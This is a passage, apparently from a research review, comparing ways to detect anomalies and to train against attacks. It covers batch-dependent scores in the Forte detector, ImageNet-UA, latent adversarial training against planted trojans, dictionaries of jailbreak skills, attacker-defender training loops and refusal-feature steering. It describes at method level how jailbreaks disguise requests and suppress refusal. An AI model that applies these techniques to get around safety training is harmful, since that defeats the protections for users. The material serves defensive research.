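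| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt | Other new prompts |

Precision and recall mean something different here than they usually do for a detector's alarms. The features also overlap, because precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero.

Three encoders each produce four features of a prompt, giving 12 numbers. Ganguly and colleagues fit a final model to the 12 numbers of the safe stand-in prompts, using either a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture, which here describes the data as a sum of 1 to 64 bell-shaped distributions. The less likely a new prompt's 12 numbers are under this model, the higher the prompt's score.

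### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts that the system scores at the same time. A prompt on its own has no neighbours in its batch, so neither feature has a value. In a larger batch, a prompt's score can change depending on what other users ask.

Recall also depends on the size of the batch. Ganguly and colleagues prove that if new and reference prompts come from the same distribution, the expected recall is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of new prompts. With $k = 5$, that is 1% for 500 prompts and about 16% for 32. If a developer fitted the detector with 500 stand-in prompts and then scored live traffic in batches of 32, even safe prompts would look unlike the ones used for fitting.

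The same definitions cause a more serious problem. Suppose one attack arrives in a batch with 31 safe prompts. Its ball reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among those 31. Because the safe prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, a reference prompt is as likely to be close to the attack as any of them is, however strange the attack is. The attack's expected recall is therefore $k/32$, exactly the value for a safe prompt, and coverage is no more informative. If every prompt were scored alongside a fixed set of safe ones, other users' prompts would no longer affect the scores, but recall and coverage would then provide no information about attacks.

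These two features become useful when several similar attacks share a batch. The attacks are then each other's nearest neighbours, so their balls shrink until no safe reference prompt falls inside. Benchmarks with many attacks of one kind produce such batches, but live traffic may not. If 1% of prompts were attacks and they arrived independently, about 73% of attacks would be the only one in their batch of 32.

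Ganguly and colleagues measured how much recall and coverage, the two features that depend on the batch, contribute. With all four features, FPR@95 on four benchmarks was between 0.1% and 1.6%. With only precision and density, it was between 21% and 35%. A detector facing mostly isolated attacks should perform more like the two-feature version. On the benchmark where that version did best, removing recall and coverage raised FPR@95 from 1.6% to 20.8%. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, this would reduce the share of alarms caused by real attacks from about 38% to 4%.

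In *Forte*, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage turn the method into a two-sample test, which compares one group of inputs with another. They write that this is "usually not a problem in production", because the inputs to be checked are normally a mixture of normal and abnormal ones. That answer is adequate only if the mixture contains enough similar attacks. In *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024) write that methods that compare a statistic with its typical value are effective for groups of abnormal inputs but not for individual ones. The example code for Forte in the *Tutorials* of ICICLE, a US research institute for AI, passes the detector a list made up entirely of abnormal images, which is the most favourable case possible if the software looks for neighbours within that list.

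Batches can also cause false alarms. If a news event prompts many users to ask nearly the same harmless question, their prompts become each other's nearest neighbours and their balls shrink, just as they do for a cluster of attacks. Ganguly and colleagues built the detector into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and scored batches of 32 requests while the model was writing. The detector added at most 6% to the running time, but this speed test does not show how well it catches a lone attack.

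### When abnormal images look more likely

*Forte* also illustrates a long-standing failure of density models. A model trained on one kind of image may not give other kinds a lower likelihood. Ganguly and colleagues tested this with Glow, a type of neural network that calculates a likelihood for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then compared its likelihoods for held-out CIFAR-10 images with those for images from other collections.

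For photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.065, so the model rated a house number as more likely than an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph about 93% of the time, even though its training data contained no house numbers. The same score worked well on celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.914, but was close to chance on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs from other categories.

| Score (AUROC) | House numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 |
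|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.065 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.481 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| DoSE | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.569 |
| Forte with a Gaussian mixture | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

One cause is that the most likely point in a high-dimensional distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. In a Gaussian cloud with 1,024 dimensions, the density at the centre is roughly $10^{222}$ times that at a typical sample. Yet practically no samples fall there, because almost all lie in a thin shell around the centre, like the one Ganguly and colleagues found for safe texts. An image of uniform grey may occupy a similar central position among photographs. Mahalanobis distance also fails to flag a point at the centre, since it gives that point a score of zero, the most normal score possible.

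A typicality test is meant to fix this by flagging inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.870 but lowered it for faces. A likelihood ratio compares the model's likelihood with a second likelihood meant to capture background detail. DoSE, which combines several statistics from the same kind of model, did well on both house numbers and faces but hardly better than guessing on CIFAR-100.

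High dimension is probably only part of the explanation. Ganguly and colleagues cite work arguing that the models estimate likelihood badly, and they suspect that such models respond more to pixels than to what a picture shows. Forte's much better results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with that suspicion, because its encoders represent content. However, its results also rely on recall and coverage, so they may be partly due to the large number of abnormal images in the test.

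### When the score changes direction

Reversing the sign of the likelihood score would raise the detector's AUROC from 0.065 to 0.935 for house numbers but cut it to 0.086 for celebrity faces. To choose the right sign, the developer would have to know which kind of abnormal image to expect.

Even with a single feature and a perfectly fitted model, the same detector, built from the same normal data, can detect some abnormal inputs well and do worse than chance on others. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the score is the distance from 0. If abnormal inputs have the same centre and a standard deviation of 8, the AUROC is 0.84. If their standard deviation is 0.5, they cluster where normal inputs are densest, and the AUROC drops to 0.16.

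Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, looked for such reversals in three image collections, each with ten classes. They treated one class at a time as abnormal and fitted detectors to the other nine, using three standard scores and two representations, raw pixels and an autoencoder's compressed codes. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 3% of cases with pixels and 23% with compressed codes. On both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, it fell below 0.5 in 43% of cases with pixels and 50% with compressed codes.

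The authors link these reversals to overlap between the classes. They measure overlap as the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class, which was about 24% for Fashion-MNIST and between 76% and 84% for the other two datasets. Random labels would give about 90% with ten classes of equal size, so the representations barely separated the photographs by class. Some of the reversals were slight, especially on Imagenette, where a third or more of the AUROCs were within 0.05 of guessing. On CIFAR-10 with compressed codes, only 3% were that close, so most of its reversals were substantial.

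For many images, a modern encoder would probably separate the classes better than raw pixels or a small autoencoder, as Forte's results suggest. Ascárate and colleagues answer that a better result on a labelled test does not show what a low score means for an unseen kind of anomaly. Their evidence for using overlap as a warning sign is limited, because the six combinations of collection and representation form only two groups, one with low overlap and one with high.

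Modern text encoders do not prevent the problem either. When Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate the preferred responses in hh-rlhf from the rejected ones, which often differed by only a few words, every method they tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. With Mahalanobis distance, the harmful prompts in some ordinary collections usually looked more normal than the safe ones. The AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.23 on XSTest and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct. Many of these prompts are short, plainly worded instructions, which may place them near the middle of a varied collection of safe text. The same distance usually ranked toxic messages correctly, as less normal than safe text. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the safe prompts alone.

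## The case for training on attacks

A few labelled attacks can give a developer information that no amount of normal data can. In the earlier example of cooking and chemistry requests, one labelled attack would show the developer which topic the attackers use and therefore which to flag.

Real attacks contain similar information about harm, sometimes in fine detail. Novelty detectors did little better than guessing on hh-rlhf, but a classifier trained on its labels at least has examples of the wording that people objected to.

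Examples of one kind of abnormal input help with another only if the two have something relevant in common. Otherwise, they can mislead. For example, a developer who reversed the Glow image model's score because of its results on house numbers would make it far worse at detecting celebrity faces.

Training on attacks also lets the model itself give the right answer. This matters most for the car approaching the altered stop sign, and less for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training, because the right answer to a jailbreak is usually a refusal. But a model can also refuse one part of a request and help with the rest, or answer a harmless question in Swahili that a novelty detector would have flagged as strange.

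### The min-max objective

Adversarial training in the narrow sense solves a problem that Casper and colleagues credit to work by Madry and colleagues in 2017:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training input with the correct answer $y$, and $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that an attacker may make. The expression in brackets is the loss after the worst change in $S$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible.

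Developers usually search for the worst change by projected gradient descent, because no formula gives it for a neural network. The search starts from a random change in $S$ and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel. It then moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the total change is now outside $S$, replaces it with the nearest change inside. After several repetitions, the outer update adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image. With ten steps per search, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, which accounts for most of the extra computation. The search may still miss the worst change, so a low loss during training doesn't prove that the model is safe, even within $S$.

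$S$ usually limits the size of the change. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 8/255 of the brightness range. An $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each runs from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ limit of 5 allows a change of about 3/255 to every value. The same limit also allows an attacker to change 25 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

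Every change in $S$ must leave the correct answer the same, or the model trains on false labels. Small changes to pixels almost always preserve the answer. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a suitable set is much harder to define.

Adversarial training can make a classifier ignore features that an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose an image has one strong feature with a value of 1 and 100 weak features with a value of 0.1 each, all pointing to the correct class. A classifier that adds them up gets a score of 11, and any positive score gives the right answer. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 lowers the score by 20.2, to −9.2, and the classifier fails. Adversarial training drives the weights of the weak features to zero, because the attacker can change each value from 0.1 to −0.1. The trained classifier relies only on the strong feature,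 and its score stays at 0.8 or above under the same attack.

Another attacker might put a sticker over the strong feature, changing its value to −1, and leave the weak ones alone. The original classifier still scores 9 and gives the right answer, but the adversarially trained one scores −1 and fails. Training against one set of changes has removed the model's protection against another.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, describe when such protection carries over. They write $L_N(f)$ for a model's expected loss after the worst change in a set $N$. If the attacker's set $T$ lies inside the training set of changes $S$, then $L_T(f)$ cannot exceed $L_S(f)$, and training against $S$ is enough. If $T$ contains $S$ and more besides, $L_T(f)$ is at least as large as $L_S(f)$ and may be far larger. Dai and colleagues prove a limit on the difference:

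$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

The function $h$ gives the features that the model extracts before its final layer, and the constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ cap how fast the loss and that final layer can change. A model therefore loses little if attacks barely change its features. The developer cannot calculate the right-hand side because it depends on the unknown set $T$, so Dai and colleagues instead penalize changes in the features across $S$. This helps if features that change little under known attacks also tend to change little under unknown ones, which the mathematics cannot guarantee.

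### ImageNet-UA

Before 2019, researchers mostly tested adversarially trained models on the same type of attack used in training. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced a score for robustness to attacks not used in training. In a paper of the same title, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used that score in a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, which became the standard objection to relying on adversarial training for protection against unseen inputs.

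Kang and colleagues designed four new attacks for the test. JPEG alters an image in the compressed form used by JPEG files, Fog and Snow imitate bad weather, and Gabor covers the picture with patterned noise. Each attack searches for the most damaging version of its distortion. Random snowfall hardly affects a classifier, for example, but a search finds lighter snowflakes that cause confident mistakes. The test also includes Elastic, which warps the image, and $L_1$, which limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

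The researchers trained 48 models on a 100-class part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and attacked each at six strengths $\varepsilon_k$. For each attack $A$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator adds up the model's accuracy under attack. The denominator adds up the best accuracy the researchers obtained by training directly on $A$. A score of 50 means the model is right half as often as models trained on this attack.

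| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against $L_\infty$ | Mean score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the $L_\infty$ limit from 4 to 32 improved the score against $L_\infty$ attacks by 16 points but lowered the mean score against unforeseen attacks by more than 10 points. A developer who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks would have seen steady progress and missed the decline against other attacks. The weak and strong features in the simple classifier suggest one way this can happen.

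Kang and colleagues' results are better than their conclusion that existing defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks" suggests. Training on $L_2$ raised the mean score from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped against every attack except Fog, including some that look nothing like a small change in pixels. The average may be slightly inflated because the $L_1$ attack is closely related to $L_2$. However, models trained directly on an attack scored above 80 and often above 90. Training on $L_\infty$ as well as $L_2$ doubled the computation for a gain of only 0.2, so adding more known attacks did not look like a way to close the gap.

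AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, also helped somewhat. It raised the mean score of an otherwise similar model from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

### What later versions found

The 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) made ImageNet-UA much harder. It included nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and used all thousand ImageNet classes. The main score became a model's unweighted average accuracy under eight attacks, including ones that pixelate the image or add coloured polygons or rings like wood grain.

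ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 1.6% accuracy across the eight attacks after ordinary training, 10.0% after $L_\infty$ training and 13.9% after $L_2$ training. Adversarial training also cut its accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to about 55%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but its lead comes from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% compared with 6.9% for $L_\infty$ training. Averaged over the other seven attacks, $L_2$ training scored 10.2% and $L_\infty$ training 10.4%. Against the polygons, both adversarially trained models were right less than 1% of the time.

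DINOv2, a large model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored best, at about 27%. Because it is much larger than ResNet-50, comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of training method from that of size, so it can't settle whether general progress in AI will do more for robustness than training on attacks. A fairer comparison is between ConvNeXt models of about 89 million parameters. The ordinary version scored 9.7% and an adversarially trained version 22.3%, though the latter was nearly eight points less accurate on unaltered images. DINOv2 did better than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt against the polygons, keeping 46.2% accuracy compared with 2.5%, but worse against JPEG, keeping 14.3% compared with 39.0%.

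Several additions made adversarial training transfer better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, mixing the training pictures with complex patterns raised the score of an $L_\infty$-trained model from 37.3% to 45.1%, while the same mixing without adversarial training reached 15.0%. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the best model trained with a simple limit on the size of each change scored 22.6%. Measuring that size by how different the change looks to people raised the score to 26.2%, and adding the penalty proposed by Dai and colleagues raised it to 29.5%.

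Kaufmann and colleagues report that a method for resisting several size limits at once raised the CIFAR-10 score from 21.4% to 51.1%, but most of that gain may come from a weak baseline. Elsewhere they report 45.8% for the same type of network trained on $L_2$ alone.

### Searching in hidden activations

The image results suggest that the choice of $S$ limits what adversarial training can do. Latent adversarial training applies $\delta$ to the model's hidden activations instead of the input. If $h_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns an input into activations and $g_\theta$ is the part that turns activations into an answer, the objective becomes

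$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Suppose certain activations in a text classifier respond to descriptions of injury. An attacker who wants to hide an injury has to find wording that keeps those activations low, and there may be countless ways to do it. Latent adversarial training lowers the activations directly and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. In principle, this covers all the wordings at once. But some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any possible input, so part of the training may prepare the model for situations that can't happen.

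Casper and colleagues took the 18 held-out attacks in their image test from ImageNet-UA. They also planted trojans in the model, which are hidden triggers that make it give a chosen wrong answer, and tried to remove them by training on clean data. Latent training had a 68% advantage over ordinary adversarial training against the held-out attacks, and the same advantage when the trigger was a small patch pasted onto the image. When the trigger was an ordinary object in the scene, the advantage shrank to 1.5%.

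In a language model with 7 billion parameters, latent training removed planted trojans better than ordinary adversarial training did with one set of training conversations, but less well with another. In some configurations, both methods entrenched the trojans further, as did training with random changes to the activations.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to which layer the search alters. They tried several layers and kept one that did well on both clean and robust performance. If they used the held-out attacks for that comparison, the results are probably somewhat optimistic, because a developer can't compare layers on attacks that are still unknown. They did not test jailbreaks, the case that matters most for a deployed chatbot.

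### Whether new jailbreaks recombine old ones

Training on attacks would be much more promising if new attacks mostly reused old techniques. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh et al., 2026) proposes that jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks, such as presenting a request as academic research. If that is right, training a model on attacks that cover these skills can prepare it for the next jailbreak, even if the developer can't predict what that jailbreak will be.

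The researchers started from 32 papers on jailbreaks published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated process compared harmful requests with their disguised versions and extracted 16,901 descriptions of skills, many of them near-duplicates. It then compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives. In a dictionary of this type, a list of numbers $s$ represents each skill, and a weighted sum of a few primitives $d_j$ approximates it:

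$$s\approx\sum_{j} w_j\,d_j,\qquad \text{with most of the weights } w_j \text{ equal to zero}$$

Language models wrote a readable name and definition for each primitive.

To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, reconstructing a later skill took only about five to seven primitives on average. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its score for explaining unseen skills rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5.

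If the hypothesis were false, skills from after the cutoff would have been hard to reconstruct, or would have needed dozens of primitives each. The score would have dropped whenever a new family of attacks appeared and recovered only after the dictionary included that family. Training on combinations of old skills would also have given little protection against later attacks.

The evidence is encouraging, but the test is easier to pass than it may seem. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, so even "a few primitives" can be combined to describe many different attacks. Broad descriptions make the test easier still. A primitive such as "gives the request a misleading context" would fit almost any jailbreak, including one that no defence had prepared for. A useful control would be to build a second dictionary from randomly selected papers of all dates. If it explained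 the remaining attacks no better than the first dictionary explains later ones, that would be good evidence that little new had appeared after the cutoff.

The later attacks also span only about three months, and they come from published work by researchers who read one another's papers. Attackers with other habits, or automated attackers, may recombine existing techniques less.

Dabas and colleagues used their dictionary to train models against attacks as well as to explain attacks afterwards. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, rewrites harmful requests with varied combinations of primitives and trains the model to resist them. On two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it made responses less harmful under unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, while refusals of harmless requests stayed low. One of the trained models resisted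 most attack families better than o4-mini, a much more capable OpenAI model, and had a similar rate of needless refusals.

Dabas and colleagues also found that covering more skills mattered beyond the effect of more training data. This may explain why Sangfor's added examples in classical Chinese didn't help with requests hidden in mathematical symbols, since the two disguises may rely on different skills.

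The hypothesis is about how attackers disguise a request, so it helps little when the harm itself is new. Sangfor's gambling requests were undisguised, so recombining the entries in a dictionary of jailbreak skills would not have produced them.

### An attacker and a defender that train in turn

Developers can also use another model to search for new attacks. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) set up a loop between a 32-billion-parameter attacking model and a defending model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. GPT-4o first extracted strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks to give the attacker a starting point.

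The attacker then worked through about 4,000 harmful goals, using its failed attempts on each goal to write new ones, while two other models judged whether the defender's responses were harmful. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker on its successful attacks, then trained the defender to refuse them. The defender's training also included 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful and harmless prompts that sound dangerous to keep it from refusing too much. They ran this loop twice and measured progress on 100 goals kept out of training, counting a goal as a success for the attacker if any of eight attempts worked.

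| Attacker | Defender | Goals on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | At the start | 55% |
| After its first training | At the start | 73% |
| After its first training | After one retraining | 4% |
| After its second training | After one retraining | 9% |
| After its second training | After two retrainings | 7% |

The fall from 73% to 4% is large, but the defender had just trained on successful attacks from the same attacker. The style of attack was the same even though the goals were new, so many of these attacks were probably variants of ones the defender had trained on. The rise to 9% is more informative because the attacker had adapted its methods to the new defender and still made little progress. Role-play and fiction fell from about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round to under 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions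 largely replaced them. The last improvement, from 9% to 7%, is only two goals out of 100 and could be chance.

A low success rate can also reflect a weak attacker. When Wang and colleagues used a weaker attacker with 7 billion parameters, it succeeded on only 8% of goals against the original defender, which the stronger attacker beat 73% of the time. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If every goal were equally hard and every attempt independent, a success rate of 7% with eight attempts would rise to about 60% with a hundred. Some goals are surely harder than others, so the true figure would be lower, but probably well above 7%.

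The fairest test of transfer used five attacks from outside the ten papers. Their average success rate fell from 20.75% to 7.85% over the two rounds. Three of the five had never worked against the original defender, and the fourth's success rate fell from 3.75% to 1.25%. Nearly all the improvement came from the fifth, whose success rate fell from 100% to 96% after one round and to 38% after two. That drop is hard to interpret because a fixed rule had counted all of this attack's attempts against the original defender as successes, while a language model used as a judge classified most of them as failures. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in how the defender worded its responses.

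The defender's average score on eleven tests of general ability stayed at about 56%. Within that average, its score on one programming test rose from 28.7% to 42.7%, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a language model that another team had hardened by latent adversarial training. The five outside attacks succeeded against it only 2.25% of the time on average, less often than against either retrained defender. But attacks from the loop, which the attacker had developed against other models, succeeded on 39% of goals at the start of the loop and 60% by the end. The model had also become much less useful, solving 3.8% of problems on a second programming test, compared with 57.2% for the defender at the start of the loop. Training against attacks on hidden activations therefore doesn't guarantee general protection against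 jailbreaks, and a model that resists one group of unseen attacks may still be vulnerable to another.

Newer methods presented at ICML 2026 train the attacker and the defender at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* argues that when the two take turns, attackers keep refining outdated attacks and defenders lag behind. Its method uses one model for both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and *MAGIC* use two separate models that adapt to each other throughout training. A better search can find more attacks, but it still depends on a judge that recognizes the harm. If the judge had the same gap as Sangfor's guard model, it would label harmful answers about gambling as safe, and the defender would never train on them.

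### Training on simulated activations

Jailbreaks that take different forms may still have much the same effect inside the model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) report that attacks on language models share a mechanism, which is to suppress one direction in the model's activations, the "refusal feature". If so, a developer could reproduce this effect during training without writing any jailbreaks.

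*Steering Beyond the Support*, another ICML paper from 2026, takes a similar approach and also has a min-max structure. The inner step starts from the model's activations when it refuses a plainly harmful request. It looks for directions in which those activations can move, without using labels or examples of jailbreaks, and pushes them along these directions to simulate a model that has stopped refusing. The outer step trains a small additional component that moves the simulated activations back towards refusal and leaves those of harmless requests largely unchanged. When the model is in use, this component corrects its activations as it answers.

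In tests on three language models and six well-known families of jailbreaks, most attack success rates were below 5%. Training used no examples from these families, so the results are better evidence of transfer than success against variants of known attacks would be. As training went on, the simulated activations also covered more of the range that real jailbreaks produce, which supports the proposed explanation. But the jailbreaks tested were not designed to get around this defence, and an attack that worked through some other internal change might fall outside the simulation.

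The method also needs harmful requests that the model already refuses, because it starts from their activations. It can therefore extend those refusals to new disguises of the same kinds of harm, but not to requests that the model does not recognize as harmful.

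## The case for combining normal data with some abnormal examples

A model trained on attacks has gaps where nobody has labelled the harm, and a detector trained only on normal data relies on the assumption that attacks fall outside the normal range. A third option is to train one detector on both kinds of data. The plentiful normal data roughly determine what the detector accepts, and a smaller set of abnormal examples adjusts the boundary.

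Combining the two takes some care, because an ordinary classifier trained on normal and known abnormal examples can accept inputs that resemble neither, as the dog classifier did with the raccoon. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure labels a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy.

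For example, suppose healthy readings average 120 and sick ones 150, both with a standard deviation of 10. The best classifier trained on equal numbers of each accepts every reading below 135. It treats a reading of 80 as about 15 million times more likely to come from a healthy patient than from a sick one.

Lau and colleagues add random inputs to the training data and label them abnormal. The abnormal class then has the density

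$$q(x)=c\,k(x)+(1-c)\,u(x)$$

where $k$ is the density of the known abnormal examples, $u$ is an even spread over all possible inputs, and $c$ is the share of abnormal examples that are known ones. If half of the abnormal examples are random readings between 50 and 250, the best classifier accepts only readings from about 96 to 136. With random readings alone, which amounts to setting a threshold on density, it would accept about 100 to 140. The sick patients lower the upper limit, where their readings overlap with healthy ones, and the random readings supply a lower limit.

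The researchers tested this on NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic with four types of attack. They trained a neural network on normal traffic and one type of attack. The types it had not seen included denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, and probes, which look for weak points. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is higher when a detector catches more attacks with fewer false alarms.

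| Random examples per real training example | Denial of service (AUPR) | Probes (AUPR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.180 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 |
| Guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 |

Without random examples, the classifier did worse than guessing on both types of attack. Adding one random example for every thousand real ones fixed most of the problem. The effect on known attacks is unclear because the paper's text and results table differ on which type was in the training data.

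Lau and colleagues also prove that as all three sets of examples grow, the network's error approaches the lowest possible for this mixture of known and random anomalies. The guarantee doesn't cover new attacks that follow another distribution, and it weakens quickly as the number of features grows. For 384 features, the size of the text embeddings in their tests, halving the bound would take roughly $10^{58}$ times as many examples if the smoothness and noise parameters are both 1. Random examples still improved detection of 19 of the 24 unseen anomaly types across five datasets, so the method works better in practice than the theorem alone suggests.

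### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure uses real data from elsewhere, such as photographs from the web, as the abnormal examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took classifiers that could already sort normal inputs into classes and trained them further to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(x')\big],\qquad L_{\text{OE}}(x')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln f_k(x')$$

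Here $x$ is a normal input of class $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, and $f_k(x')$ is the probability the model gives class $k$ out of $K$. The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying normal inputs. The second is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 10% for each class adds a penalty of 2.30, while one that gets 91% for a single class and 1% for each of the others adds 4.15. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. In use, the detector flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

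Adding outliers to the training data lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 across several collections of unfamiliar images from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier that sorts photographs into 200 categories, the average fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers separate from the test images and did not adjust the method to each test collection.

The outliers used in training can be very different from the inputs that the detector later has to catch. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emoji, with FPR@95 falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. A plausible explanation is that ordinary training only teaches the classifier to tell digits apart, so it may label a curved branch as a 3 with high confidence. Training with photographs as outliers penalizes high confidence on images without digits, and this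 lowers its confidence on emoji too. Outliers can help as long as they differ from normal inputs in some of the same ways as later anomalies do.

Outlier exposure also partly corrected density models' tendency to assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. For PixelCNN++, a density model like Glow, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758, but the FPR@95 remained high at 86.9%.

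The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 detector trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers reached an average AUPR of 0.785. Thirty classes raised it to 0.851, and adding more classes hardly helped. When the outliers were normal images with added noise, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Images generated to lie close to the classifier's boundary helped much less than real photographs.

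### Learning from a few photographs

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found that image detectors needed surprisingly few outliers in training. They mostly used a one-versus-rest test, which treats one class of a labelled collection as normal and all the others as abnormal. For example, a detector might train on airplanes and then have to flag cars, birds and frogs. They repeated the test with each class as the normal one and averaged the results. They took the training outliers from another collection, leaving out the classes used as anomalies in the test.

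In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a hypersphere classifier, which keeps the one-class idea of gathering normal examples around a centre. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's representation of an input and the centre is at zero, the loss is

$$\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{ for a normal input},\qquad -\ln\left(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x')\rVert^2}\right)\ \text{ for an outlier}$$

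The first part of the loss pulls normal inputs towards the centre, and the second pushes outliers away. An outlier at a distance of 0.1 from the centre has a loss of 4.61, and one at a distance of 2 has a loss of 0.02, so distant outliers have little influence. Without outliers, the method reduces to Deep SVDD, which can fail by mapping every input to the centre. Outliers prevent this, because an outlier exactly at the centre would have an infinite loss.

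The ordinary classifier generalized well from a few outliers, even though it has no such centre and in theory should have done badly. With just 64 random images as outliers, it beat the leading methods of the time on a test with 30 ImageNet classes. With 128, it was competitive with the leading unsupervised methods on CIFAR-10. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski et al., 2022) extended these experiments, and the table shows its results with full sets of outliers.

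| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | ImageNet, 30 classes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| CSI, the leading method without outliers or pretraining | No | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| Hypersphere classifier | Yes | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 0.961 | 0.977 |
| CLIP, used as it is | No | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| CLIP, trained further | Yes | 0.996 | 0.999 |

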